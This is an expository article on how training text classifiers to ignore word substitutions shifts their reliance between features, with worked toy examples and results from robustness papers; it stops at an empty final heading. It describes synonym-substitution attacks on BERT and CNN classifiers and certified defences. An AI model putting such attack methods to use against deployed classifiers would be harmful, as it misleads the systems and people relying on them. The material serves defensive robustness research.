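# Side effects of training text classifiers to ignore changes of wording

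## How a text classifier is trained to ignore changes of wording

A text classifier is a program that reads a text and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Neural networks learn this task from texts that people have labelled, and they often learn to react to wording in ways that no human reader would. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) reports that the accuracy of BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, fell from 91% to 20.1% on film reviews from the IMDB dataset when words were replaced with synonyms chosen to mislead it.

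The standard remedy is to train the classifier for invariance, which means giving the same output before and after a change of wording. Invariance training is any method that rewards this property. It reduces errors of the "discovered" kind, but it also changes which features of a text the classifier relies on and can add errors that the usual robustness scores do not show.

### Features, transformations and two kinds of error

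A sentiment classifier takes a text x, such as the review "the movie was good", and outputs f(x), a probability for each label. The correct label, here "positive", is written y. A feature is any property of the text that can affect the output, such as a word, a spelling or the mention of a film genre. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy ℓ(f(x), y), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. This loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

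An invented classifier, small enough to compute by hand, illustrates all the methods. It adds up one weight per word and turns the sum s into a probability of "positive", 1/(1 + e^−s). The weights are 1.0 for "good", 1.6 for "excellent", −0.1 for "admirable", 0.2 for "movie", −0.4 for "film", and 0 for "the" and "was". "Admirable" has a negative weight because it is rare and appeared in a few bad reviews. "Film" has one because the harsher reviewers in the training data happened to prefer that word.

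Feature reliance is how much the output changes when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. Deleting "good" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.77 to 0.55, and changing "movie" to "film" instead lowers it to 0.65. The classifier should rely on "good" because it is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds wherever the classifier is used. "Film" is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, define the distinction causally. A film's genre may be correlated with low ratings, but changing the genre that a review mentions would not change whether the review is favourable. The survey by Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, also describes a looser usage,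 in which a spurious rule is one that works for most examples but fails in general.

A transformation is a rule that changes a text, such as replacing a word with a synonym, paraphrasing or changing an inflection. It is label-preserving when the correct label stays the same. Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022) give two examples in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*. Contracting "What is the matter?" to "What's the matter?" preserves the sentiment, whereas changing "I love pizza" to "I hate pizza" reverses it. They add that whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the task. Inserting random words into an article rarely changes its topic, but it does change the answer if the task is to judge grammar. Wang and colleagues stress that a transformation can preserve the label without preserving the meaning. For example, "the movie was good and lasted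 two hours" has the same sentiment label as "the movie was good" but says something more.

The perturbation set of a text contains all the changed versions that a training method or an attack may use. Jia and colleagues build it from word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses near one another. For each word, they take up to eight nearest neighbours within a distance limit, in a vector space adjusted so that antonyms lie far apart. They allow every combination of replacements, so the median IMDB review has 10^31 versions. They drop replacements that a language model scores as implausible in context when they test the classifier, but not when they train it, so they train it to ignore a wider set of changes than they test.

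If "movie" may become "film", and "good" may become "excellent" or "admirable", the running example has a perturbation set of six texts.

| Text | Sum s | Probability of "positive" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the movie was good | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| the movie was excellent | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| the movie was admirable | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| the film was good | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| the film was excellent | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
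| the film was admirable | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

The last row is a fickle error: the prediction changes although the correct label has not. In an obstinate error, the prediction stays the same although the correct label has changed. For example, if "not" has a weight of −0.3, the classifier gives "the movie was not good" a probability of 0.71 and calls it positive. Both terms come from *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022), which defines them for texts that the classifier first gets right. The paper gives an example of each from a BERT model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. Given "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and a rewording of it, the model correctly answered "duplicate". Replacing "digital" with "digitized" changed the answer to "non-duplicate", a fickle error. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" left the answer as "duplicate",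 with 97.6% confidence, an obstinate error.

### Training on changed copies

Data augmentation is the simplest method. For each training text one draws K versions x₁, …, x_K at random from the perturbation set, gives them the original label, and minimises the ordinary loss on all of them:

ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x₁), y) + … + ℓ(f(x_K), y)

In the table, a random version has an average loss of 0.46 against 0.26 for the original, and this higher loss now leads training to correct the weights of "film" and "admirable". But a handful of random draws from 10^31 versions will seldom include the most damaging combinations. Jia and colleagues used K = 4 with a convolutional network (CNN), which slides short windows over the text. Its accuracy on IMDB under an attack that searched for damaging synonyms rose from 7.9% to 35.2%. Even with K as large as 64, accuracy under attack was still not high.

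Adversarial training replaces the random draw by a search. At each step an algorithm looks through the perturbation set B(x) for the version with the highest loss, and training lowers the loss on that version:

minimise, on average over the training data, the maximum of ℓ(f(x′), y) over x′ in B(x)

In the example the search would return "the film was admirable", with its loss of 0.97. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, gave this term and the ordinary loss equal weight. They count 2,951 versions of the sentence "you 've seen them a million times" with up to three typing errors, if each wrong letter must be next to the right one on the keyboard. A computer can check all of these but not 10^31, so in practice adversarial training uses the worst text that the search finds, which may not be the worst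 text there is. Jia and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because a search at every training step would have been too slow.

Both methods tell the classifier the correct label of the changed text. A consistency penalty compares two outputs instead:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x′))

Here D measures the difference between the outputs for the original and the changed version, and λ sets the weight of that difference in the total loss. For "the movie was good" and "the film was admirable", the two probabilities differ by 0.39. The penalty does not depend on the label y, so a classifier whose weights are all zero would have a penalty of zero, and only the ordinary loss prevents training from producing such a classifier. Some versions compare internal representations rather than outputs. One of the losses that Chen and colleagues tested includes the distance between the network's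 representations of a sentence and its synonym version, along with another term that pushes antonym versions away.

A more recent type of penalty needs no changed text. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) computes an upper bound on how fast each output of a network layer can change with each of its inputs, and adds the sum of these bounds to the loss. In a BiLSTM, a network that reads text word by word in both directions, the sum fell from 96.50 to 45.33 on IMDB reviews. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also penalises the rate at which that sensitivity changes. Penalising the sum of bounds lowers sensitivity to a step from "good" towards "bad" as well as to a step from "good" towards "admirable", so the ordinary loss has to restore whatever sensitivity the task needs.

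### Certified training

Certified training aims to prove that the prediction stays the same for every text in the perturbation set. Its best-known form, interval bound propagation (IBP), calculates bounds that are guaranteed to cover the worst text in the set, instead of searching for that text. Jia and colleagues apply IBP as follows.

1. For each word, take the vectors of the word and all its permitted replacements. Record the smallest and the largest value in each coordinate, which gives a box that contains all of them.
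2. Pass the box through the network layer by layer. Where a layer multiplies by a positive weight, the upper end of the input interval gives the upper end of the output. Where the weight is negative, the lower end does.
3. At the last layer, assume the least favourable values within the intervals. The resulting loss, u(x, y), is at least as high as the loss on any text in the perturbation set.
4. Train the network to lower a mixture of the two losses, (1 − κ) · ℓ(f(x), y) + κ · u(x, y), where κ lies between 0 and 1.

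In the toy classifier, the interval for "movie" runs from −0.4 to 0.2 and the one for "good" from −0.1 to 1.6. The sum therefore cannot fall below −0.5, and u is 0.97, which equals the worst loss in the table. Real word vectors have hundreds of coordinates, which makes the box too large. Its corners combine the lowest coordinate of one synonym with the highest of another, and most points inside it belong to no word. Huang and colleagues reduce the excess by capping the number of substitutions and using a tighter shape than a box. Jia and colleagues let the network learn a transformation of the word vectors before it computes the box. Without this step, they could not get a CNN above 52.2% certified accuracy, the share of texts with a guaranteed correct prediction. With it, training shrank the intervals by moving the vectors of neighbouring words closer together, so the guarantee depends in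 part on giving the rest of the network similar vectors for synonyms.

The excess grows with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for IBP with BERT, because the bounds become too loose in so deep a network. SAFER avoids the problem by treating the network as a sealed box. Ye and colleagues give each word a list of up to K replacements. At every training step they replace each word by a random entry from its list, itself included, and minimise the ordinary loss on the result:

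the average of ℓ(f(Z), y) over random versions Z of x

This is close to data augmentation, except that the original text is not treated differently from its variants. The larger difference is at prediction time, when the program draws many random versions of the input, classifies each one, and outputs the majority answer. Five of the six texts in the table are classified as "positive", so the output is "positive".

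The guarantee follows from the overlap between lists. Suppose an attacker changes "good" to "admirable". If the two words have identical lists, the random versions are the same as before and the vote cannot change. If the lists overlap only in part, each label's share of the vote can shift by at most q, which is 1 minus the product of the overlaps at the changed words. The prediction is safe if the winning label leads by more than 2q. In the example, the lead is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. If the attacker changes both "movie" and "good" and the overlap is 90% at each, q is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the guarantee holds because 2q is 0.38, but at 80% overlap 2q rises to 0.72 and the guarantee fails.

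Longer lists overlap more, but they also contain words that are less alike. For a CNN on IMDB, Ye and colleagues found that going from 20 to 100 replacements per word raised certified accuracy from 65.6% to 81.2%, while accuracy on unchanged texts barely changed (88.5% to 88.1%). With 1,000 replacements, certified accuracy fell to 65.1% and accuracy on unchanged texts to 67.5%. The lists come from chains of synonyms, and meaning can shift along a chain. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group, including "good" and "bad". Keeping only the nearest K words limits this shift. *Text-CRS* (2023) limits it further by choosing close synonyms more often than distant ones.

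Estimates of how much SAFER lowers accuracy differ. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, which proposes a competing method, reports that accuracy on unchanged texts fell from 96% to 82%, and attributes the drop to links between unrelated words. Chen and colleagues used SAFER to train BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 83.8%. Differences in the task and the length of the lists probably explain most of the gap between these results.

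### Invariance to whatever an editor leaves alone

Counterfactually augmented data seems at first to be the opposite of all this, since the point is to change the label. Kaushik and colleagues hired crowd workers to rewrite film reviews under three instructions: the opposite label must apply, the text must stay coherent, and the worker must make no unnecessary changes. In one case "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became "one of the wildest", and three stars became eight. The classifier then trains on both versions, each with its own label:

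ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x*), y*)

The method belongs here because of its third instruction. For example, suppose an editor changes "the movie was good" (positive) to "the movie was bad" (negative), and "bad" has a weight of −1.0. The toy classifier gives the two texts probabilities of 0.77 and 0.31 of being positive. A training step raises the weight of "good" in proportion to the first error, 0.23, and lowers the weight of "bad" in proportion to the second, 0.31. "Movie" occurs in both texts, so its weight receives both changes, which nearly cancel. Words that the editor left unchanged appear once under each label, so they don't help predict the label within the pair. The method therefore trains the classifier to respond to the edited part and ignore the rest.

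Kaushik and colleagues trained a BiLSTM on original reviews, and it scored 79.3% on originals but only 55.7% on edited ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edited reviews, and genre was no longer a useful predictor in the combined data. BERT trained only on originals had lost less accuracy on the edited reviews. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) later relaxed the third instruction in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. They had a language model generate versions with larger edits because, they argued, minimal edits produce simplistic changes.

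### What a robustness score reports

Papers on invariance training usually report accuracy on unchanged texts, called clean accuracy, and one or more measures of how the classifier behaves when texts are changed. Accuracy under attack is the share of texts that the classifier still labels correctly after a search for changes that cause errors. Because the search may miss some of these changes, accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robustness within the perturbation set. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. For the CNN that Jia and colleagues trained with IBP, the limits were 75.0% and 74.2%, so the true value is known almost exactly. For the CNN trained with augmentation, they were 35.2% and 0.3%. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the search finds a change that causes an error.

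When the change is a synonym, all these measures treat the original label as the correct answer for every changed text, so none of them can detect an obstinate error. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything would have an attack success rate of 0%. Clean accuracy would reveal that failure, but it is little help in detecting subtler ones, because an ordinary test set contains few pairs of texts that differ by one decisive word. The scores also rely on the changed texts keeping their label, and Wang and colleagues report that a significant portion do not.

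A score also holds only for the set of perturbations used to compute it. Using SAFER with BERT, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. Bouri and Saoud report that the same combination has 9.5% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, a common synonym attack, compared with 10.3% for unprotected BERT. The two results could both be right if the attack used words outside the certified lists, or if the test left out the voting step. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified methods assume knowledge of the attacker's synonyms.

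The definition of the set has nevertheless hardly changed. Bouri and Saoud in 2025 and Bouri and colleagues in 2026 still take the eight nearest words within a fixed distance, citing the 2019 work for this setting, and ask for the same prediction for every combination. In both papers they report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, but do not set out to count obstinate errors.

On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted by topic, Bouri and colleagues (2026) report that their CNN has an accuracy of 63.3% on clean text and 90.7% under attack. The second figure is higher because it counts only texts that the classifier got right before the attack. Over all texts, it is roughly 57%. The rival figure of 67.3% also appears in the 2025 paper, which mentions no such restriction, so much of the reported 23.4-point gain may come from excluding texts that the classifier had already got wrong.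 The 2026 paper's introduction also calls the 90.7% "certified", although it comes from an attack.

### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is any change in the classifier's behaviour that invariance training causes, other than the intended invariance. For example, Jia and colleagues measured a drop in clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for their IBP-trained CNN. It would also be a side effect if the classifier relied less on the word "good" or started labelling "the movie was bad" as positive. The definition includes beneficial changes too, such as when the classifier relies less on a spurious feature that no one had targeted.

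Fickle errors that remain after invariance training show that it fell short of its intended effect, so they do not count as side effects. Errors that the classifier would have made anyway do not count either. The toy classifier, for example, misread "not good" before any invariance training. To attribute an error to the training, we need to compare the classifier with a second one that has the same architecture and data but was trained in the ordinary way. Chen and colleagues made that comparison for SAFER with BERT and its successor RoBERTa. They found that fickle errors became easier to provoke in the ordinary models and obstinate errors became easier to provoke in the SAFER-trained models.

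## How the training moves weight from one feature to another

A text usually contains several features that predict its label. When invariance training penalizes the use of one, the classifier puts more weight on the others, because it must still predict the label correctly to reduce the ordinary loss. This happens whether or not the other features are reliable, because training can't distinguish a core feature from a spurious one that predicts the label throughout the training data. The effect occurs even in a linear classifier with two features.

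### A classifier with two features

Let the label y be +1 or −1, equally often, and let each feature be a noisy copy of it:

x₁ = y + n₁  
x₂ = 0.5y + n₂

The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In film reviews, x₁ might measure how favourable the opinion words are, and x₂ might measure how much of the vocabulary belongs to a popular genre. The classifier computes s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the sign of s. Least-squares training finds the weights that minimise the average of (y − s)².

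Only five averages matter. Since y² is always 1, x₁² averages 1 + 1 = 2, x₂² averages 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and x₁x₂ averages 0.5. The products with the label, x₁y and x₂y, average 1 and 0.5. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for each weight gives two equations:

2w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1  
0.5w₁ + 1.25w₂ = 0.5

Their solution is w₁ = 0.444 and w₂ = 0.222, so the classifier gives the better feature twice the weight.

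Now suppose that a label-preserving transformation shifts x₁ by a random amount δ, with mean 0 and variance 3, and leaves x₂ alone. A synonym might do this if it changes the strength of an opinion word but not the genre. The output changes by w₁δ, so a consistency penalty on the squared difference averages 3w₁². Training on the shifted copies would add the same term to the loss, because the shift is independent of everything else. The penalty changes only the first equation:

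5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1  
0.5w₁ + 1.25w₂ = 0.5

The weights are now w₁ = 0.167 and w₂ = 0.333. Nothing about x₂ changed, but w₂ rose because it depends on w₁. The second equation gives w₂ = 0.4(1 − w₁), so every 0.1 taken from w₁ adds 0.04 to w₂. A smaller w₁ leaves more of the label unexplained, and x₂ is the only other feature that can explain it.

The harm this does depends on whether x₂ is a core feature or a spurious one. If it is core, the only harm is a fall in accuracy from 87% to 81%. If it is spurious, its relation to the label may reverse when the classifier is in use, so that x₂ = −0.5y + n₂. For texts with y = +1, s is then normally distributed with mean w₁ − 0.5w₂ and standard deviation √(w₁² + w₂²), and accuracy is the probability that s is positive. With the ordinary weights, the mean is 0.333 and the standard deviation is 0.497, a ratio of 0.67, which gives an accuracy of 75%. With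 the penalised weights, the mean is 0.167 − 0.167 = 0, so accuracy is 50%.

Putting the same penalty on x₂ has the opposite effect. The second equation becomes 0.5w₁ + 4.25w₂ = 0.5, which gives w₁ = 0.485 and w₂ = 0.061. Accuracy after the reversal is 82%.

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Accuracy as in training | Accuracy after x₂ reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.444 | 0.222 | 87% | 75% |
| Penalty on x₁ | 0.167 | 0.333 | 81% | 50% |
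| Penalty on x₂ | 0.485 | 0.061 | 85% | 82% |
| Same penalty on both | 0.190 | 0.095 | 87% | 75% |

The outcome therefore depends on which feature the penalty applies to. An equal penalty on both features shrinks the weights but keeps their ratio, so no prediction changes. The usual scores would not reveal the bad case, in which the penalty is on x₁. That classifier has become much less sensitive to the transformation, and a developer could easily accept its six-point drop in clean accuracy in exchange for robustness.

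Compensation occurs here because the two features carry overlapping information about the label, which makes the average of x₁x₂ equal to 0.5. If the noise terms had a covariance of −0.5, that average would be zero and w₂ would not change.

A set of synonyms usually penalises both spurious and core features. In the toy sentiment classifier, allowing "movie" to become "film" discourages reliance on a spurious word, while allowing "good" to become "admirable" discourages reliance on a core one. The relative size of the two penalties depends on how much the permitted replacements change each feature. Features that no synonym changes, such as the length of a review or the name of a director, are not penalised, so the training is likely to move weight to them.

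### How the attacker's limits direct the shift

Adversarial training replaces the random shift with the worst one an attacker can find. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, work out what this does to a linear model that predicts a number Y from normally distributed features X. Y depends only on the core features and noise, but the spurious features correlate with the core features. The attacker may add any change δ of size at most ε to the features.

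The size of a change can mean several things. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the features, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the change as a vector, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. The theorem covers them all with one formula. For weights θ, the average squared error under the worst attack is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

where σ² is the average squared error without an attack, c₁ is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and c₂ is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. The term ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights in the norm dual to the attacker's. If the attacker's norm is ℓp, the dual is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

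If the prediction for some input is off by r, the attacker can move it by at most ε‖θ‖ and will move it in the direction that increases the error, so the squared error becomes (|r| + ε‖θ‖)². The average of |r| for a normal variable is c₁σ, so expanding the square, averaging and collecting terms gives the formula. Adversarial training therefore penalizes the size of the weights, and the attacker's norm determines how that size is measured. To show the difference between norms, the last two columns use the weights from the two-feature example and give the largest shift in the output per unit of ε, before and after a quarter of the first weight moves to the second feature.

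| Attacker's limit | Size of the weights | Weights 0.444 and 0.222 | Weights 0.333 and 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, total change | largest weight | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| ℓ2, length of the change | square root of the sum of squares | 0.497 | 0.471 |
| ℓ∞, largest single change | sum of the absolute weights | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Spreading the weight over more features reduces the damage an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can do, and spurious features work as well for this as core ones. It does not help against an ℓ∞ attacker, which can change every feature at once by as much as it could change one alone.

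The theorem shows only that the best weights under attack generally differ from the true ones and may put weight on spurious features. To find the direction of the change, Moayeri and colleagues solved the formula numerically for a model with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with ε. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it rose only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones, so that a change of size ε disturbed them relatively little. When they then broke the correlation between core and spurious features, the performance of the model with access to all five features fell more than that of a model restricted to the core features, for every norm. The analysis assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, and it ignores errors from a limited training set.

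The same paper also tests twenty publicly available image classifiers that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They cover two network sizes, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and five values of ε for each type of attack. ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto new backgrounds, and the paper measures reliance on the background, the spurious feature, by how much accuracy drops when the new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. This drop was larger than in ordinarily trained networks for nine of the ten ℓ2 models but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models. For the larger network with the strongest ℓ2 training, accuracy dropped by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training. On Waterbirds, where most training images show land birds on land and water birds on water, all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than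 their ordinarily trained counterparts when the background did not match the bird.

Adversarially trained networks also have lower clean accuracy, which could make them look worse on any new test. Moayeri and colleagues therefore compared each network's accuracy on two other test sets with its accuracy on ImageNet. On images with noise and blur, which damage object and background alike, the robust networks lost no larger a share of their accuracy than the ordinary ones. They lost a larger share on photographs of household objects in unusual settings and positions. This suggests that the larger loss comes from reliance on spurious features rather than a general weakness. However, in a wider network, ℓ∞ training sometimes reduced reliance on the background below that of ordinary networks, which the linear theory does not predict.

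In a further experiment, the researchers tinted images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, so that the tint predicted the class, and then trained networks in the ordinary way. When the tint also predicted the class in the test images, networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, and their advantage was up to four times as large as on unattacked images. A spurious feature can therefore raise a network's robustness score as long as it still predicts the class.

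All this evidence comes from images, and there does not appear to be a comparable test of adversarially trained text classifiers. The linear analysis suggests two predictions for text. When an attacker may replace every word at once, as in the perturbation set that Jia and colleagues used in 2019, changing one word does not limit changes to the others, which resembles the ℓ∞ case. The weight should then move towards features that the permitted replacements barely affect. A limit on the number of changed words, such as the three typing errors that Huang and colleagues allowed, is closer to the ℓ1 case and should favour spreading the weight over many words. These predictions may not hold for real networks, which compute their features from words in ways that the linear model leaves out.

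### Penalising the spurious feature in text

Some text experiments have tested the favourable case, in which the training targets a feature that researchers believe is spurious. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) penalises reliance on words that correlate strongly with a label in the training data. It reports better results on adversarial test texts and good performance on ordinary ones. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) replaces words that probably cause the label with their antonyms and gives the resulting texts the opposite label. The classifier then puts more weight on causal words and less on other words.

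In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained for this task tend to answer "follows" when the two sentences share many words, which leads to errors on the HANS test set. One of the methods they tried reweights the training examples and pairs the main model with a small one that is given only the suspected shortcuts, so that the main model gains little by learning them again. This method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65% and lowered accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points.

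Another method in the same comparison erased the directions in the network's internal representation that encoded the shortcuts. BERT's score on MNLI fell by about 15 points, presumably because those directions also encoded information needed for the task. The penalty on x₂ in the two-feature example cannot remove useful information in this way, because the spurious feature in that example is a separate number.

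Ravuru and Srivastava also found that a correlation in the data doesn't reliably show what a model uses. They edited each suspected shortcut out of texts and measured the change in the output. BERT relied on nine of ten shortcuts and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although that pairing is strongly associated with one label. So two models trained on the same data may weight features differently before the penalty is applied, and the same penalty could push them towards different substitutes. Each of these methods suppresses a chosen feature, which is the part of the mechanism that matters here, though none is invariance training in the strict sense.

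### When the better feature is harder to learn

In the linear example, both features are given as numbers. A network has to construct its features from words, and some, such as the scope of a negation, are much harder to construct than others, such as the presence of a single word. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, asked whether discouraging an easy but unreliable feature leads a network to learn a reliable but harder one.

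They used artificial texts, each a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The weak feature was the presence of the number 2. The strong feature, which alone determined the label, took one of four forms:

- the number 1 occurs somewhere in the sequence;
- the sequence begins with the same number twice;
- the first and last numbers are equal;
- two adjacent numbers are equal anywhere in the sequence.

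To rank the forms of the feature by difficulty, the researchers estimated how many bits a network needs to encode whether the feature is present, given the sequences. The estimates ranged from 280 bits for the first form to about 250,000 for the last.

Each network began with 200,000 training sequences, half containing both features and half containing neither, so that the number 2 predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then added two kinds of counterexamples. Weak-only sequences contained a 2 but not the strong feature and had label 0, while strong-only sequences had the strong feature but no 2 and had label 1. They trained 1,191 small LSTMs, which resemble the BiLSTM but read in only one direction. These covered four strong features and ten amounts of each kind of counterexample, from 0 to 100,000, with about three runs of each combination. The researchers tested every network on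 10,000 sequences for each of the four combinations of the weak and strong features.

Adding weak-only sequences improved accuracy on weak-only test sequences (a regression coefficient of 0.37) but had no significant effect on strong-only ones (0.03, p = 0.25). The networks learned that a 2 does not guarantee label 1, but on average they did not become better at recognising the strong feature when the 2 was absent. Adding strong-only sequences improved accuracy on strong-only test sequences (0.46) but slightly reduced it on weak-only ones (−0.14).

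The results depended heavily on how difficult the strong feature was. When it was the presence of a 1, networks learned to use it even with 10,000 sequences containing both features for every weak-only one. When it was a pair of equal neighbours, they stopped using the 2 but did not fully learn to use the strong feature, even with equal numbers of both-feature and weak-only sequences. They learned the right rule only when training included large numbers of strong-only sequences. Jha and colleagues therefore claim only partial support for their hypothesis that augmentation makes networks unlearn weak features without learning strong ones.

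Small amounts of augmentation could give misleading results. With up to about 2,000 strong-only sequences, or 1% of the training data, accuracy on strong-only tests rose while accuracy on sequences with neither feature stayed flat or fell. The networks had probably switched from the rule "no 2 means label 0" to the rule "no 2 means label 1". Both rules use only the weak feature, but the second scores better on strong-only sequences. Accuracy rose on all four kinds of test at once only with more counterexamples, and no rule based on the 2 alone can achieve that. When strong-only sequences made up around 1% of the data, adding weak-only ones sometimes made results worse. The researchers suspect that the networks then relied on other accidental patterns, such as particular pairs of numbers.

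People can usually produce weak-only examples. A template can generate many pairs of sentences that share words without one following from the other, but pairs where one follows from the other without shared words generally need a human writer. The experiment suggests that the easier kind of augmentation is also less likely to teach the intended feature.

It is less clear how far this applies to language models, because Jha and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, on one weak and one strong feature at a time. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) summarises a 2021 follow-up, which found that pretrained models also tend to generalise from the features that are easier to extract. However, pretraining can change which features are easy to extract. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that a model pretrained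 to fill in hidden words is more robust to spurious words than one trained from scratch. The amount of training data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the size of the training set to predict which feature a network will rely on, and confirms the predictions on partly artificial datasets.

A wording cue like the one in the toy classifier can still be easier for a pretrained model to pick up than the feature that should decide the label. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) measured the description lengths of features in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A shorter description length means a feature is easier to extract. In one sentiment task, the choice between "film" and "movie" took 113 bits and the target feature took 174.

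### Hiding the subject of medical articles

Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, tested two ways of suppressing a spurious feature on a practical task. Their classifier was SPECTER2, a pretrained model for scientific documents. It reads the title, abstract and indexing data of a medical article and assigns it any of 61 labels for how the study was done, such as "cohort study" or "randomised controlled trial". The article's subject should not affect its labels, but some subjects are correlated with certain study designs. The data consisted of 166,192 articles, including 33,205 in the test set.

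In the first method, masking, the researchers replaced the names of drugs, diseases, body parts, genes, places and bodily processes with category markers in half of the training articles. In the second, domain-adversarial training, a second classifier is trained to predict 53 subject headings from the network's internal representation, and training adjusts the representation so that this classifier fails. Despite its name, this method uses no attacked texts.

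To test the results, the researchers replaced every such name in the test articles with another of the same type, so bowel cancer might become bladder cancer. They also deleted, inserted and swapped random words. The F1 scores below combine precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the classifier assigns). The last column shows the number of correct labels that disappeared after the changes.

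| Training | F1, clean | F1, changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

Masking accounts for nearly all the gain on changed articles. Domain-adversarial training slightly raised the clean score, but the score still dropped by 0.095 from clean to changed articles, as it did after ordinary training. Masking did not visibly lower the overall clean score, but on the 22 labels that matter most for reviews of medical evidence, it lowered the clean score from 0.689 to 0.685. Masking also made the classifier assign labels more freely, since precision on clean articles fell from 0.677 to 0.656 while recall rose from 0.658 to 0.680.

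That habit by itself can lower the attack success rate, which does not count wrongly added labels. It does not explain the whole improvement, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all decision thresholds, also rose on changed articles, from 0.637 to 0.659. The remaining drop does not measure reliance on the subject alone, because random deletions can also remove the words that describe the method.

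Masking all training articles instead of half lowered F1 to 0.661 on clean articles and 0.591 on changed ones. Evidently, either some of the hidden names were legitimately useful to the classifier, or the network had adapted too much to text with markers.

Ming and colleagues computed gradient-based scores for how much each word contributed to the classifier's output, and compared the ordinary model with the one that combined both methods. The combined model gave more weight to words that name the study design, where the article contained them, and less to the names of diseases, drugs and other subjects. It was also more likely to correct the ordinary model's errors when such design words were present. The shift in weight is the favourable one from the two-feature example, here in a real text classifier. Because the comparison leaves out the models trained with one method alone, it does not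 show which method moved the weight. Gradient scores also estimate only indirectly how much a model relies on a word, because no words are changed.

Individual articles show that the training can either correct errors or introduce them. The ordinary model gave a trial of anaesthetics in eye surgery a probability of 0.452 of being a randomised trial in humans. Domain-adversarial training raised this to 0.696, with more weight on "prospective" and "randomized". The ordinary model also recognised a trial on pigs as a veterinary randomised trial, with a probability of 0.559, but the combined model missed it at 0.495. The training had taught the network to hide 53 subject headings, including "Animals", even though the species is part of the definition of a veterinary trial. Ming and colleagues describe a similar risk for case reports, where a phrase such as "a 45-year-old man" is good evidence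 that the article describes a single patient.

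## Failure to react when the meaning changes

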